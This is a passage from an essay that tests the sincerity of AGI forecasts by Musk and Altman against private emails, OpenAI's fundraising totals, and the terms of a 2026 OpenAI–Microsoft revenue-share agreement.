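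Even a private forecast may be exaggerated on purpose. Musk wrote in 2016 that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, then explained that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". He wanted his colleagues to work urgently and wasn't trying to impress investors.

### Whether the money matches the dates

OpenAI's nonprofit raised far less than the $1 billion Musk wanted it to announce in November 2015, although financial commitments should be harder to fake than statements. Musk argued that $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He said that the commitment was real and that he would cover whatever other donors didn't. According to OpenAI's figures in Fortune (2024), the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from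 others. OpenAI published these figures during its dispute with Musk, but the gap is too large to be explained by how it presented them.

The emails give more support to OpenAI's explanation for seeking profits. OpenAI says it had to change its structure to attract enough capital, and Musk had privately told the company that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Needing that much money is consistent with a sincere attempt to build AGI, but we would also expect it of a company that simply wanted to grow.

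Large spending on data centres is weak evidence too, since they can serve chatbot users as well as train AGI. Contracts whose value depends on AGI are more informative. In April 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. Under the earlier terms, the payments would have ended once the expert panel verified AGI. If Altman still expected AGI by January 2029, as he had said a year earlier, he was giving up a chance to end the payments about two years early.

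That chance may not have been worth much, because the panel might have rejected OpenAI's claim or payments might have reached the cap before 2029. OpenAI also gained the right to sell all its products through other cloud companies. The deal suggests that OpenAI wasn't willing to bet much on reaching AGI early and having an independent panel recognise it, but it doesn't prove that Altman had stopped believing his forecast.
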